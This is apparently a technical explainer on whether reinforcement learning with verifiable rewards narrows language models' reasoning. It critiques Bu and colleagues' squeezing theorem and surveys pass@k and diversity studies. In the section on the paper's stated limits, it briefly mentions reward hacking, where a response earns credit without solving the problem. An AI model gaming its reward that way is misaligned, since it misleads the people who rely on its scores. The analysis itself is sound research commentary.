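A question state represents a type of question, such as "is decimal x greater than decimal y?" Several tasks can share a question state but have different right answers. For example, 3.9 is greater than 3.11 if they are ordinary numbers, but 3.11 is the later one if they are software versions. Each task specifies the right answer state for each of its question states and a set of valid paths to that answer. Every easy path to the right answer is valid, as are some hard ones.

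In the decimals example, comparing digits from left to right is the easy valid path and doing the arithmetic is the hard one. For comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0, only the arithmetic is correct.

How often is a valid path correct? Bu and colleagues set the chance by formula. If $P(o)$ is the base model's probability of path $o$, then on a random instance of the task

$$\Pr(o \text{ is correct}) = \frac{P(o)}{\sum_{o' \text{ valid}} P(o')}.$$

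They also assume that one path's correctness on an instance is independent of another's. They base the formula on the common practice of measuring an instance's difficulty by the base model's pass rate. If the model seldom solves an instance, the paths that solve it must be ones it seldom takes.

Their simulation uses a graph small enough to check by hand, with four layers of two states each. Call the two states in each layer A and B. The task that the simulation trains on, Task 1, has four valid paths:

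| States in layers 2 and 3 | Type | Base probability | Instances it solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | easy | 41.3% | 72.8% |
| A, B | hard | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| B, A | hard | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| B, B | hard | 7.5% | 13.2% |

The remaining 43.2% of the probability goes to paths that end at the other answer.

### The premises, one by one

Theorem 3.1 covers four training methods. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient. RAFT samples responses, keeps the correct ones, and fine-tunes on them as if they were written examples. The other two are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and GRPO. The premises are these:

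1. The policy is the table of logits, and it starts at the chain's exact probabilities.
2. The task has at least one easy valid path, and its hard valid paths number on the order of $M$.
3. A valid path's chance of being correct is proportional to its base probability, independently of the other paths.
4. Training has no KL penalty.
5. Every update follows the exact average gradient. For PPO and GRPO, the advantage estimates are accurate and the clipping works as intended.
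6. Training lasts long enough, which means a number of steps of order $L^2 M^L \log(ML/\epsilon)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is any small number.

Under these premises, each hard valid path ends up with probability at most $\epsilon$. If every correct path for an instance is hard, the expected reward on that instance is also at most $\epsilon$.

Premise 5 rules out chance as a cause of the loss. Small groups that happen to miss the rare path would add to it. Premise 6 means that the theorem describes the long run. With ten likely steps per state and ten layers, $M^L$ is ten billion, so the theorem can't be used to predict how much a training run of a few thousand steps will lose.

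### Why the unlikely step loses ground

The proof looks at a state where an easy path and a hard path part ways. It uses the advantage of a single step, rather than of a whole sample:

$$A(s,s') = Q(s,s') - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ before the model takes its next step, and $Q(s,s')$ is the expected reward once it has moved to $s'$. In Proposition 3.2, the base model's step along the easy path has a positive advantage, and its step along the hard path has a lower advantage. In the formal version in the appendix, the hard step's advantage is negative.

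The small graph shows where the gap comes from. If the model is at state A in layer 2, the path probabilities imply that it moves to A in layer 3 with probability 10/11 and to B with probability 1/11.

After the likely step, half of the continuations reach the task's answer, and that path is right on 72.8% of instances, so the step's average reward is $0.5 \times 0.728 = 0.364$. After the unlikely step, ten out of eleven continuations reach the answer, but that path is right on only 13.2% of instances, so the average reward is 0.120. Weighted by how often the model takes each step, the overall average is 0.342. Subtracting it gives the likely step an advantage of +0.022 and the unlikely step an advantage of −0.222.

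An update changes each logit by

$$\Delta z_{s'} = \eta\, d(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)\,A(s,s'),$$

where $d(s)$ is the probability that a path visits $s$. This is the earlier "probability times advantage" slope, applied to one step at a time. The easy step's logit rises and the hard step's falls. Since the ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, the ratio of hard to easy gets smaller:

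$$\frac{\pi_{\text{hard}}}{\pi_{\text{easy}}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\pi_{\text{hard}}}{\pi_{\text{easy}}}\; e^{\Delta z_{\text{hard}} - \Delta z_{\text{easy}}}.$$

The paths' accuracies stay fixed while the policy changes, so Bu and colleagues argue by induction that the ratio shrinks at every update. Eventually the easy paths hold nearly all the probability.

The result depends mainly on premise 3. In the small graph, the unlikely step reaches the task's answer 91% of the time, against 50% for the likely step. Training favours the likely step only because the unlikely step's path is right on so few instances. If every valid path were right on the same share of instances, the unlikely step would be worth nearly twice as much as the likely one. The first updates would then favour it, at least until training made the likely step's continuations more reliable.

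The general proof also depends on premise 3, more than its layout suggests. It multiplies the value of an unlikely step by the small probability of taking that step, although $Q$ is defined for a model that has already taken it. Without this extra factor, the gap remains only because premise 3 makes the paths after that step correct so much less often.

The part about RAFT needs a bigger repair. Bu and colleagues differentiate through the sampling as well as the fine-tuning, which multiplies each push by $1 + \log \pi$. That factor is negative for any step with a probability below 37%, so it would make correct steps less likely, including easy ones, which start at around $1/M$. In practice, RAFT holds its selected samples fixed while it fine-tunes on them. With 0/1 rewards, its average push then has the same direction as REINFORCE's, so the REINFORCE argument also proves the theorem's conclusion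 for RAFT.

Kim and colleagues prove that training the same kind of policy with PPO can make unlikely steps more likely, so the graph and the softmax don't by themselves cause those steps to lose probability. They first let random walks explore a cluster, then record the steps that leave it. Those steps get an advantage of 1 and all others get 0. Training then raises the probability of the rare steps almost to a chosen ceiling, and the expected time to reach a distant target falls in proportion.

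Kim and colleagues' setup differs from Bu and colleagues' in two ways. It rewards the rare step itself, without an answer key, somewhat like a curiosity bonus. Its target also typically lies many clusters away, so there is no easy route to compete with. In Bu and colleagues' model, the easy route exists and receives most of the reward.

### What the simulation found

Bu and colleagues trained their small graph on Task 1 for 1,000 steps, using 200 sampled instances, and tested it on 200 more. They also measured how this training affected a second task, which starts from the other question state and ends at the other answer. The table gives the percentage of generated paths that were valid and easy, valid and hard, or invalid.

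| Paths generated | Base model | REINFORCE | RAFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, easy | 21.67 | 94.33 | 95.22 | 91.82 |
| Task 1, hard | 8.07 | 3.43 | 2.33 | 5.40 |
| Task 1, invalid | 70.27 | 2.23 | 2.45 | 2.78 |
| Task 2, easy | 20.03 | 1.52 | 2.30 | 2.23 |
| Task 2, hard | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| Task 2, invalid | 78.87 | 97.62 | 96.78 | 96.73 |

On Task 1, easy paths were 2.7 times as common as hard ones before training. They became 27 times as common under REINFORCE, 41 times under RAFT and 17 times under PPO. The gap widened under all three methods, as the theorem predicts. The proof sketch also predicts that PPO widens the gap more than REINFORCE does, but here PPO widened it less.

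The graph's step probabilities give the easy path a starting share of 41.3%, but the base model's measured share is 21.67%, about half that. This discrepancy makes the exact size of the gains uncertain, but it is far too small to reverse the changes from training.

Training mostly removed invalid paths. Weighting each path's accuracy by its share gives the single-sample pass rate, which rose from about 17% in the base model to about 69% under REINFORCE. Starting from 41.3% instead, the base figure would be 32%. So average accuracy on the target task at least doubled while hard paths lost more than half of their measured share.

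If the loss of hard paths mattered, it ought to lower the success rate when the model gets many attempts, but pass@30 on Task 1 barely changed. It was 0.71 for the base model and between 0.70 and 0.72 for the three trained models. Across every method in the paper, including several that select among samples without training, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.73.

The design leaves little room for any other result. Under the independence assumption, the easy path solves 72.8% of instances, only a hard path solves another 6.9%, and no path solves the remaining 20.3%. A model that never used the hard paths could therefore still reach a pass@30 of 0.728, while one that retained every path could reach at most 0.797. With 200 test instances, each score has a standard error of about 0.03. REINFORCE also had not yet eliminated the hard paths. They still had a 3.43% share, so at least one of them appears in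 30 samples about 65% of the time.

The drop on Task 2 seems much larger, with pass@30 falling from 0.95 in the base model to between 0.35 and 0.48 after training on Task 1. But the path that Task 2 lost was its own easy one, whose probability fell from 20.03% to 1.52% under REINFORCE. At that probability, the path appears at least once in 30 samples about 37% of the time. It is right on 95.6% of instances, which gives a pass@30 of 0.35 and accounts for the low end of the reported range. The same calculation with RAFT's 2.30% gives the high end.

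Training on Task 1 alone harmed Task 2 because the easy paths of both tasks pass through state A in layer 3. From there, the base model goes to each task's answer half the time, and the training moved nearly all of that probability to Task 1's answer. The chain has no memory, so its next step from state A can't depend on which question it started from. The same kind of failure occurred in the Alice and Bob experiment of Barzdukas and colleagues, where training on one label ruined accuracy on the other. This is a real risk of training on one task and hoping to keep another, but it isn't a preference for common reasoning over rare reasoning, because the Task 2 reasoning that was lost was also common.

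### No path can be both rare and reliable

Premise 3 implies that the accuracies of a task's valid paths must add up to 1. If the digit comparison is right on 90% of instances, the arithmetic can be right on only 10%. A method can work every time only if it is the task's sole valid path.

The decimals example breaks this rule. Doing the arithmetic gives the right answer for both 3.9 against 3.11 and 0.8 + 3.1 against 2.11 + 1.0. The arithmetic is the rare path, yet it is at least as accurate as the common path, digit comparison, on every instance. The example also violates the independence assumption, because the arithmetic is right whenever the digit comparison is.

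Suppose that, in the example as Bu and colleagues describe it, the digit comparison has 99% of the probability and is right on nine instances in ten, while the arithmetic has 1% and is always right. Under the softmax equations used earlier, training on the mean of checked rewards gives the arithmetic the higher advantage from the first step, so it gains steadily and ends up with all the probability. It takes about 540 units of time to reach 50%, ten times as long as the same 1% path needed against a response that was always wrong, because the digit comparison fails only one time in ten and the arithmetic's advantage over it is small. A real run might well stop before then, or seldom sample the arithmetic at all. Even so, the averaged reward favours the rare path, which is the opposite of the theorem's conclusion.

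Some of the paper's other illustrations have the same problem. In school mathematics, the method that works on an awkward instance is often just the more general method. Factoring, a common way to solve quadratic equations, fails on $x^2 + x + 1 = 0$, which doesn't factor over the integers. The quadratic formula solves that equation and every one that does factor. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem fails for triangles without a right angle, but the law of cosines works for every triangle.

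Premise 3 fits better when each method suits its own kind of instance and the base model has learned to use each one about as often as it works. Some tasks are surely like that. Bu and colleagues also point to an analysis of 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 language models. Many of those solutions misapplied a familiar technique, for example by treating overlapping events as independent. This supports the claim that common methods fail on some instances, but it doesn't establish that the methods needed on those instances are right less often overall, which the theorem requires.

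### The policy never reads the numbers

The other important premise, which the set-up leaves implicit, is that the policy starts from a question state containing only the type of question. The instance, with its actual numbers, is drawn separately and never given to the policy, so the policy must use the same mixture of paths for comparing 3.9 with 3.11 as for the question with sums.

The mean of checked rewards is therefore a weighted average of the paths' population rewards, as it was for the mixtures of fixed policies that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed. Raising this mean favours the widely valid method. Bu and colleagues write the REINFORCE objective as this weighted average in their appendix. In their model, checked rewards and population rewards favour the same paths because the policy cannot act on the difference between the two rewards.

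The argument changes when the policy can depend on the instance. If only a hard path can solve a question, the easy path always gets a reward of 0, so the hard path has the higher advantage and its probability rises, just as the 1% path's did when it was the only correct one. The mean checked reward is then highest when the model uses the easy path where it works and the hard path where it doesn't. In the simulation, this would solve 79.7% of instances, compared with at most 72.8% for a policy that can't distinguish between them.

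A real language model lies somewhere between these cases, since a habit reinforced on nine questions can spread to a tenth that only looks like them. How far it spreads has to be measured by experiment, and can't be worked out from a table of logits with one row per type of question.

### Accuracy for whom?

If accuracy means the average over instances, the theorem contradicts the claim that averaged rewards favour "consistency rather than accuracy". Under Premise 3, the most probable valid path is also the one most often right. A policy whose choice of path can't depend on the instance has an accuracy equal to a weighted average of its paths' accuracies, which can't exceed the best path's accuracy. Such a policy is therefore most accurate when it always takes the easy path.

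In the simulation, a model that dropped every invalid path but kept the valid ones in their original proportions would have a pass rate of only 56.5%, compared with 72.8% for the squeezed model, which uses only the easy path. With 30 attempts, the diverse model would solve about 79% of instances, while the squeezed model would stay at 72.8%. The squeezed model is therefore better for producing a single answer, and the diverse one is better when a reliable checker and spare compute are available.

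The theorem shows that average accuracy goes up, but a minority of instances end with a reward near zero even though the base model could sometimes solve them. Users whose questions fall in that minority are worse off.

The premises undercut the conclusion because they imply that the minority becomes vanishingly small as $M$ grows. A hard path is less probable than an easy one by a factor that grows faster than $M$, and there are only about $M$ hard paths, so their combined share of the valid probability vanishes. By premise 3, the share of instances that they solve vanishes too. For example, 100 hard paths that are each a thousandth as probable as the one easy path would together solve at most 9% of instances, and the asymptotic assumptions require that share to keep falling as $M$ grows.

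The full version of the theorem predicts a loss in pass@k that doesn't shrink toward zero. This loss requires the hard paths to solve a fixed share of instances, which the other premises rule out for large $M$. The simulation avoids this conflict only because its unlikely steps still have a probability of one in eleven each, so the three hard paths account for 27% of the valid probability.

### The limits Bu and colleagues state, and a new title

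Bu and colleagues say they "do not overclaim" direct applicability to large models, and an appendix lists their model's simplifications. All paths have the same number of steps, and the policy is a linear softmax instead of a transformer. The model treats reasoning as Markovian, although a real language model can look back at everything it has written. It also leaves out noisy rewards and reward hacking, where a response earns credit without solving the problem.

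They add that the spread of the policy need not shrink in practice as it does in the theory. If the base model is too weak for the task, or the checker makes mistakes, updates can become erratic and the range of paths can widen. They also don't account for the extra computation that diverse reasoning requires. They leave the pros and cons of favouring common paths to later work. On this subject, Wen and colleagues start from the opposite assumption about rare paths.

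For transformers, the paper derives a first-order approximation in which the size and even the direction of the squeeze depend on how similar the network's internal representations of easy and hard paths are. If the two overlap, reinforcing one can make the other more or less likely. The argument that hard paths must lose relies on each step having its own logit, and the paper acknowledges that this isolation typically fails in large language models.

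The paper's framing has also changed. The first version, from 10 November 2025, was titled *Consistency Is Not Always Correct*, and its abstract said that the population rewards of reward models "encourage consistency rather than accuracy". In 2026 the *Foundations of Deep Generative Models* workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the paper as *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*. The abstract on the conference's page no longer mentions consistency or accuracy, and says that both RLVR and reward models favour a few high-probability paths and so forget "rare-but-crucial" ones. This claim is much closer to what the theorem proves, although whether the rare paths are "crucial" still depends on how many instances need them.

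## Which solutions trained models keep and lose

On a single question, training to increase the mean of checked rewards raises the pass rate and, at worst, eliminates other correct routes to the same answer. A real model can also stop solving some questions entirely, because habits it learns on other questions can interfere. These two losses need different measurements. Most published results count the questions a model solves within $k$ samples, which misses the first loss entirely because a question counts as solved whether the model has one route to the answer or fifty.

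### Better votes, same coverage

The first hint came in 2024, when *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning raised an instruction-tuned model's majority-vote accuracy on two benchmarks but not its pass@k. The paper attributed the gain to promoting correct responses that were already among the likely ones, not to improving the model's "fundamental capabilities". That run scored samples with a learned reward model instead of an answer key, so it is only a forerunner of the RLVR results.

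Training can change which answer wins a vote over many samples while barely changing the chance that at least one sample is correct. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 77, in 30% of samples and a wrong answer, 58, in 50%. After training, it gives 77 in 60% and 58 in 30%. A large vote returns 58 before training and 77 after, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 samples is practically 1 both times.

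### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared many RLVR-trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at $k=128$. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) reports the same reversal for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and sampled up to 1,024 times per question.

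An invented example shows why the curves cross. A model has pass rates of 5% on one question and 1% on another. Training raises the first to 60% and lowers the second to 0.01%.

| Samples per question | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% |
| 16 | 35% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 51% |

The second question hardly affects either model's score with one sample. With 256 samples, both models are certain to solve the first question, so the comparison depends entirely on the second. A larger $k$ therefore shifts the test toward questions with pass rates near $1/k$, and a twentyfold improvement on the other questions doesn't raise a model's score.

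Yue and colleagues got their most informative numbers by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on 2,000 competition questions from the Omni-MATH collection. They used eight samples per question and no KL penalty, and held back 821 more questions for testing.

| Training steps | Training questions, pass@1 | Training questions, pass@256 | Test questions, pass@1 | Test questions, pass@256 |
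|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By step 450, pass@256 on the test questions had dropped by 5.2 points, or about 43 questions. But nearly all of the useful gain in single-sample accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 dropped by only about seven questions. After that, single-sample accuracy kept rising on the training questions but barely moved on the test questions, and pass@256 fell much faster. The drop looks at least as much like a result of training too long on 2,000 questions as like an unavoidable effect of raising the mean reward.

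The paper's comparison of six algorithms supports the same conclusion. All six matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, and Reinforce++ was slightly ahead of the base model on all three question sets. These differences are under two points and may well be noise, but they don't fit the paper's statement that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones across all benchmarks.

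Pass@256 on the *training* questions also fell, from 67.2 to 64.3. The softmax equations for a single question can't explain this drop, because under them the pass rate only rises. If the model gets a question right once in 200 tries, a group of eight samples will nearly always be all wrong and produce no update. The question's pass rate then depends on the updates from other questions.

### Gained and lost, question by question

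Listing the problems a model gains and loses separately shows changes that an average can hide. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could solve 23, while its trained version could solve 19 of those 23 and no others. In a run of about 50 programming questions, the trained model lost the ability to solve four and gained the ability to solve one.

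In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale. They drew up to 8,192 samples per mathematics question and up to 16,384 for some logic puzzles, then sorted every question by which of the two models had solved it. They call the items they count "correct completions", but they treat all responses with the same verified outcome as one, so in effect they count questions, not reasoning paths.

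| Trained model | Both solved | Only trained model solved | Only starting model solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a question with a pass rate of one in 8,192 has only a 63% chance of being solved at least once in 8,192 samples, so two runs of the same model would disagree on a few questions. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. It could easily explain a split of 16 gains to 23 losses, while 48 to 175 is far too uneven to be chance alone.

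The raw counts also depend on how many questions the starting model had solved. ProRL-1.5B-v2 failed on 175 of the 2,563 questions that its starting model had solved (6.8%), and solved 48 of the 841 that its starting model had not (5.7%). These rates are similar, so the total fell mostly because the starting model had solved far more questions than it had missed. Someone with the checker and the budget for thousands of samples would still solve fewer questions with the trained model, 71.6% instead of 75.3%.

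Wu and colleagues also trained one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates written solutions, and separately with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, pass@256 rose from 63.2% to 66.9% with fine-tuning and fell to 55.2% with DAPO. On OlympiadBench, a harder competition set, it rose from 78.2% to 81.8% with fine-tuning and fell to 72.9% with DAPO. But DAPO raised pass@256 on both 30-question AIME sets, by one question on one and two on the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that the shrinkage comes from the training objective itself. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because fine-tuning also gave the model far more outside information, through the written solutions, than DAPO did through a checker's 1 or 0.

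The timing again suggests that long training causes most of the loss. In a DAPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell only from 88.0% to 86.5% in the first 120 steps, then to 79.7% by step 300.

### Guesses and temperature

The base model's advantage at large sample counts may be partly luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right at least once 12% of the time in 128 tries, 64% of the time in 1,024, and 99.97% of the time in 8,192. No language model guesses that blindly, but a model that gives many different answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance than a model that keeps giving the same few. Wu and colleagues report that a base model reaches 93.3% on AIME 2024 at $k=8192$ and its trained version 83.3%. That gap is three questions, and guesses could account for all of it.

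In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@k on AIME 2025 by 8.3 points at $k=8$ but only 1.2 at $k=128$. The paper attributes the shrinking gain to AIME's small answer space. On LiveCodeBench V6, where a program has to pass hidden tests and lucky guesses are rare, the gain at $k=128$ was still about 5 points.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule out the problem. They asked the base model to answer the AIME questions with no working, removed those it got right only occasionally, and found a similar crossing on the 18 that remained. They also checked the model's working by hand. The base model solved 25 of the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME it did so for five out of six, with a seventh case too ambiguous to judge.

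Their standard for "correct" was not very strict. One of the two base-model responses they print as examples answers a question about 900 residents and the things they own. It gives the total of four groups as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. The method is sound and the answer is not a blind guess, but the working is wrong, so the response should not count as correct under Wen and colleagues' stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K.

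Guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the crossing also occurs where answers are hard to guess. Yue and colleagues found it on three programming benchmarks, and it appears in formal theorem proving, where the checker verifies every step.

Sampling temperature also affects the comparison. A temperature of $T$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and then renormalises, so values below 1 favour the likely tokens even more. Yue and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.0 and tested at 0.6. If one opening word is 40 times as likely as another at 1.0, it is about 470 times as likely at 0.6. Rare openings therefore nearly vanish from both models' test samples, which does the most harm to whichever model was already more concentrated.

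They therefore raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied, token by token, as the base model's at 0.6. On one benchmark this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's, so the test temperature explains only a minor part of the gap.

For some newer models, raising the temperature doesn't help. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, measured pass@1 to pass@16 at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Accuracy rose with temperature for Qwen3-4B-Instruct but fell for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had further reinforcement learning for reasoning. The Thinking model typically gives its top token over 90% of the probability, so a modest rise in temperature has little effect on which tokens are sampled. The comparison used released models rather than a controlled before-and-after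 pair, and the tests stopped at 0.6 because higher temperatures could send models into endless loops.

### Rare proofs and narrower reasoning

Two studies looked at reasoning paths directly. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used Lean, a language in which a program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, so a model can't pass by reaching a lucky final answer. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO for one pass through 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. The trained model did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512.

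To find out why, they ranked each group of 32 attempts on the first 800 theorems by how probable the starting model made them. They then checked whether training had made each correct proof more probable. It usually had for correct proofs near the top of the ranking, but almost never for those at the very bottom.

This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that training neglects rare correct paths, and it comes from a reward that accepts only correct proofs. He and colleagues stress that the GRPO objective itself doesn't favor likely proofs, and they suspect that the bias comes from the optimizer. That agrees with the softmax analysis, where both correct paths had the same advantage but the common one still gained more probability. He and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and a two-layer network. However, a proof's probability is the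 product of its token probabilities, so long proofs tend to rank low, and some of the effect may be a preference for short proofs.

He and colleagues also report a contrary result. DeepSeek's released model, trained with GRPO from the same starting model, outperformed that starting model at 128 attempts, by 51.2% to 49.2% on the standard miniF2F test and by 87.5% to 83.1% on the 200 held-out theorems. DeepSeek hasn't released its training theorems, so some of the 200 may have been among them, but such overlap is less likely to explain the miniF2F gain. Narrowing at large $k$ evidently depends on the training recipe. He and colleagues' remedy, an extra reward for unlikely proofs, also turned the loss into a gain.

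Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, counted distinct responses instead. They drew 256 samples per problem on two AIME sets and a set from the easier AMC competition, using released models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and grouped responses with similar text. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong responses, partly because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses to group. It also reduced the number of distinct correct responses, which is stronger evidence of lost variety because the trained models produced more correct samples. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised the number of correct groups and kept most of the wrong ones.

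They then split the responses into sentences and grouped the sentences into 2,000 clusters, so each response became a walk from cluster to cluster. Some clusters are hubs that most walks pass through, while others are rarely visited. Visit frequency falls roughly exponentially from a model's most visited cluster to its least visited. Reinforcement learning made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, so a drop that took 500 clusters before training would take about 200 afterward. Fine-tuning made the decline about a third as steep as before training.

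The steeper curve doesn't by itself show that the trained models lost good reasoning. The graph mixes right and wrong responses, and a model that stops making many different mistakes will also concentrate on fewer steps. The count of correct groups is better evidence, but it compares character sequences, so it may count the same method twice if the wording differs.

### One format takes over

For most models, nobody outside the company knows what was in the original training data, so it is hard to say which kinds of solution were common to begin with. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data included up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, in different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2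 contains solutions in ordinary prose. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the researchers could see which format the models used.

The models nearly always settled on a single format, usually during the first pass through the questions, when accuracy also rose fastest. For one 150-million-parameter model, majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples rose by about 5%, while pass@64 fell slightly toward the end of training. *DeepSeekMath* reports a similar pattern.

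In most runs, the model ended up using mainly the format that had the highest accuracy before reinforcement learning. The final format was not always the one the model used most at the start, so averaged rewards do not simply favour whatever is common. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using TinyGSM, the more accurate of the two, almost exclusively. The 1-billion-parameter models turned to prose, which in one case had been the rarest format at the start.

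In one exception, Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training data. The starting proportions of the solution styles hardly changed and TinyGSM-style solutions were still more accurate, but the model came to favor the OpenMathInstruct1 style. It finished with lower accuracy than the model trained without the doubling, and its accuracy fell near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode.

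Choosing a format here is close to making one choice for every question, and a format's population reward is its accuracy over all the GSM8K questions. Averaging should therefore favour the widely valid method, and it mostly did. The result supports Bu and colleagues on concentration but goes against them on what the models concentrate on, which was usually the more accurate format and only sometimes the common one.

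A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the losing formats, kept pass@64 steady and barely reduced single-sample accuracy. In experiments by He and colleagues, a stronger penalty also stopped the decline at large $k$, though it brought no real improvement over the starting model. Yue and colleagues found the reverse, with much lower pass@128 under a small penalty. The three experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results conflict.

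### Agreement goes up, with or without accuracy

None of these counts measures how often a model gives the same answer again, which does increase with training. Wu and colleagues drew 32 samples per question and measured the spread of the final answers by their entropy, which is zero when all samples agree. For ProRL-1.5B, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4% while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. They describe this as a collapse onto fewer solutions, but most of these questions have one right answer, so we would expect agreement to rise with accuracy anyway.

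In *Beyond Compression* (September 2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues tested whether models still solve problems when the wording changes. They wrote three paraphrases of each of 100 competition problems, drew 16 samples per paraphrase, and counted a paraphrase as solved if at least one sample was right.

| Model | Stage | All three solved | At least one solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 26% | 53% |
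| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuned by Li and colleagues | 58% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B | Released version | 84% | 89% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Base | 5% | 22% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Fine-tuned by Li and colleagues | 21% | 46% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Released version, trained with GRPO | 20% | 45% |

Qwen made the released Qwen3-4B by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate larger ones, and not by reinforcement learning, so the rise from 26% to 84% doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes models consistent. The only final model in the table trained with reinforcement learning is DeepSeekMath's, and it is as consistent as the well fine-tuned model that Li and colleagues made. But DeepSeek started its GRPO run from its own fine-tuned model, so this comparison doesn't show whether GRPO helped.

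A model can also score higher on this measure just by being more accurate. Suppose a model has a 5% pass rate on every paraphrase, regardless of wording. With 16 tries at each, it will solve any given paraphrase 56% of the time, but all three only 18% of the time. If its pass rate rises to 30% on every paraphrase, it will solve all three 99% of the time, even though wording still has no effect. A better test would compare the pass rates across paraphrases.

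Li and colleagues also report how often the most common answer appears among 48 samples of the original question. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 20% in the base model to 37% after fine-tuning and 70% in the released version, while the number of different answers per question fell from 26 to about 2. For DeepSeekMath, the GRPO model gave about 10 different answers per question, compared with 29 for the fine-tuned model, but its most common answer was no more frequent (10.5% against 11.4%). GRPO training seems to have removed many rare answers without concentrating the samples on a single answer.

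Agreement between different models is more clearly distinct from accuracy. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on medical calculation questions. They removed any stated answer from each model's written reasoning and gave the rest to five other models to finish.

| Source of the reasoning | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the five readers | Agreement among the readers |
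|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| The same model, after GRPO | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same model, after GRPO | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

With Llama, agreement and accuracy rose together. With the DeepSeek model, readers of the trained model's reasoning agreed more than three times as often as before but were right no more often. Two readers can't both be right more often than readers are right on average, so at least ten points of the 39% agreement must have been on wrong answers. In this case, which covers a single model and 100 questions, checked rewards made readers more consistent but no more accurate. The reward measured only the model's own accuracy, which did go up.

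### Where training adds solutions

Some teams have found the opposite of what Yue and colleagues did. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@k of 7- and 14-billion-parameter models by about 10% on LiveCodeBench at every $k$ from 8 to 64, and also raised it on AIME. Wu and colleagues tested these same models and counted more losses than gains. The results are compatible, because Wu and colleagues drew thousands of samples on mostly different questions and found a near-total overlap between the base and trained models, with a small net loss.

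In *ProRL* (2025), the best-known case for new abilities, Liu and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning makes some unreachable problems solvable if it goes on long enough. They used GRPO with several additions, including a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference model. One of their models is ProRL-1.5B-v2, the one with 48 gains and 175 losses. Wu and colleagues agree that some of the gains are genuine. These came mostly on puzzles such as graph colouring, where the starting model could make the individual moves but seldom put them together. On other puzzles, such as a dice task, the starting model was already partly competent but failed to write its answer in the format the checker required.

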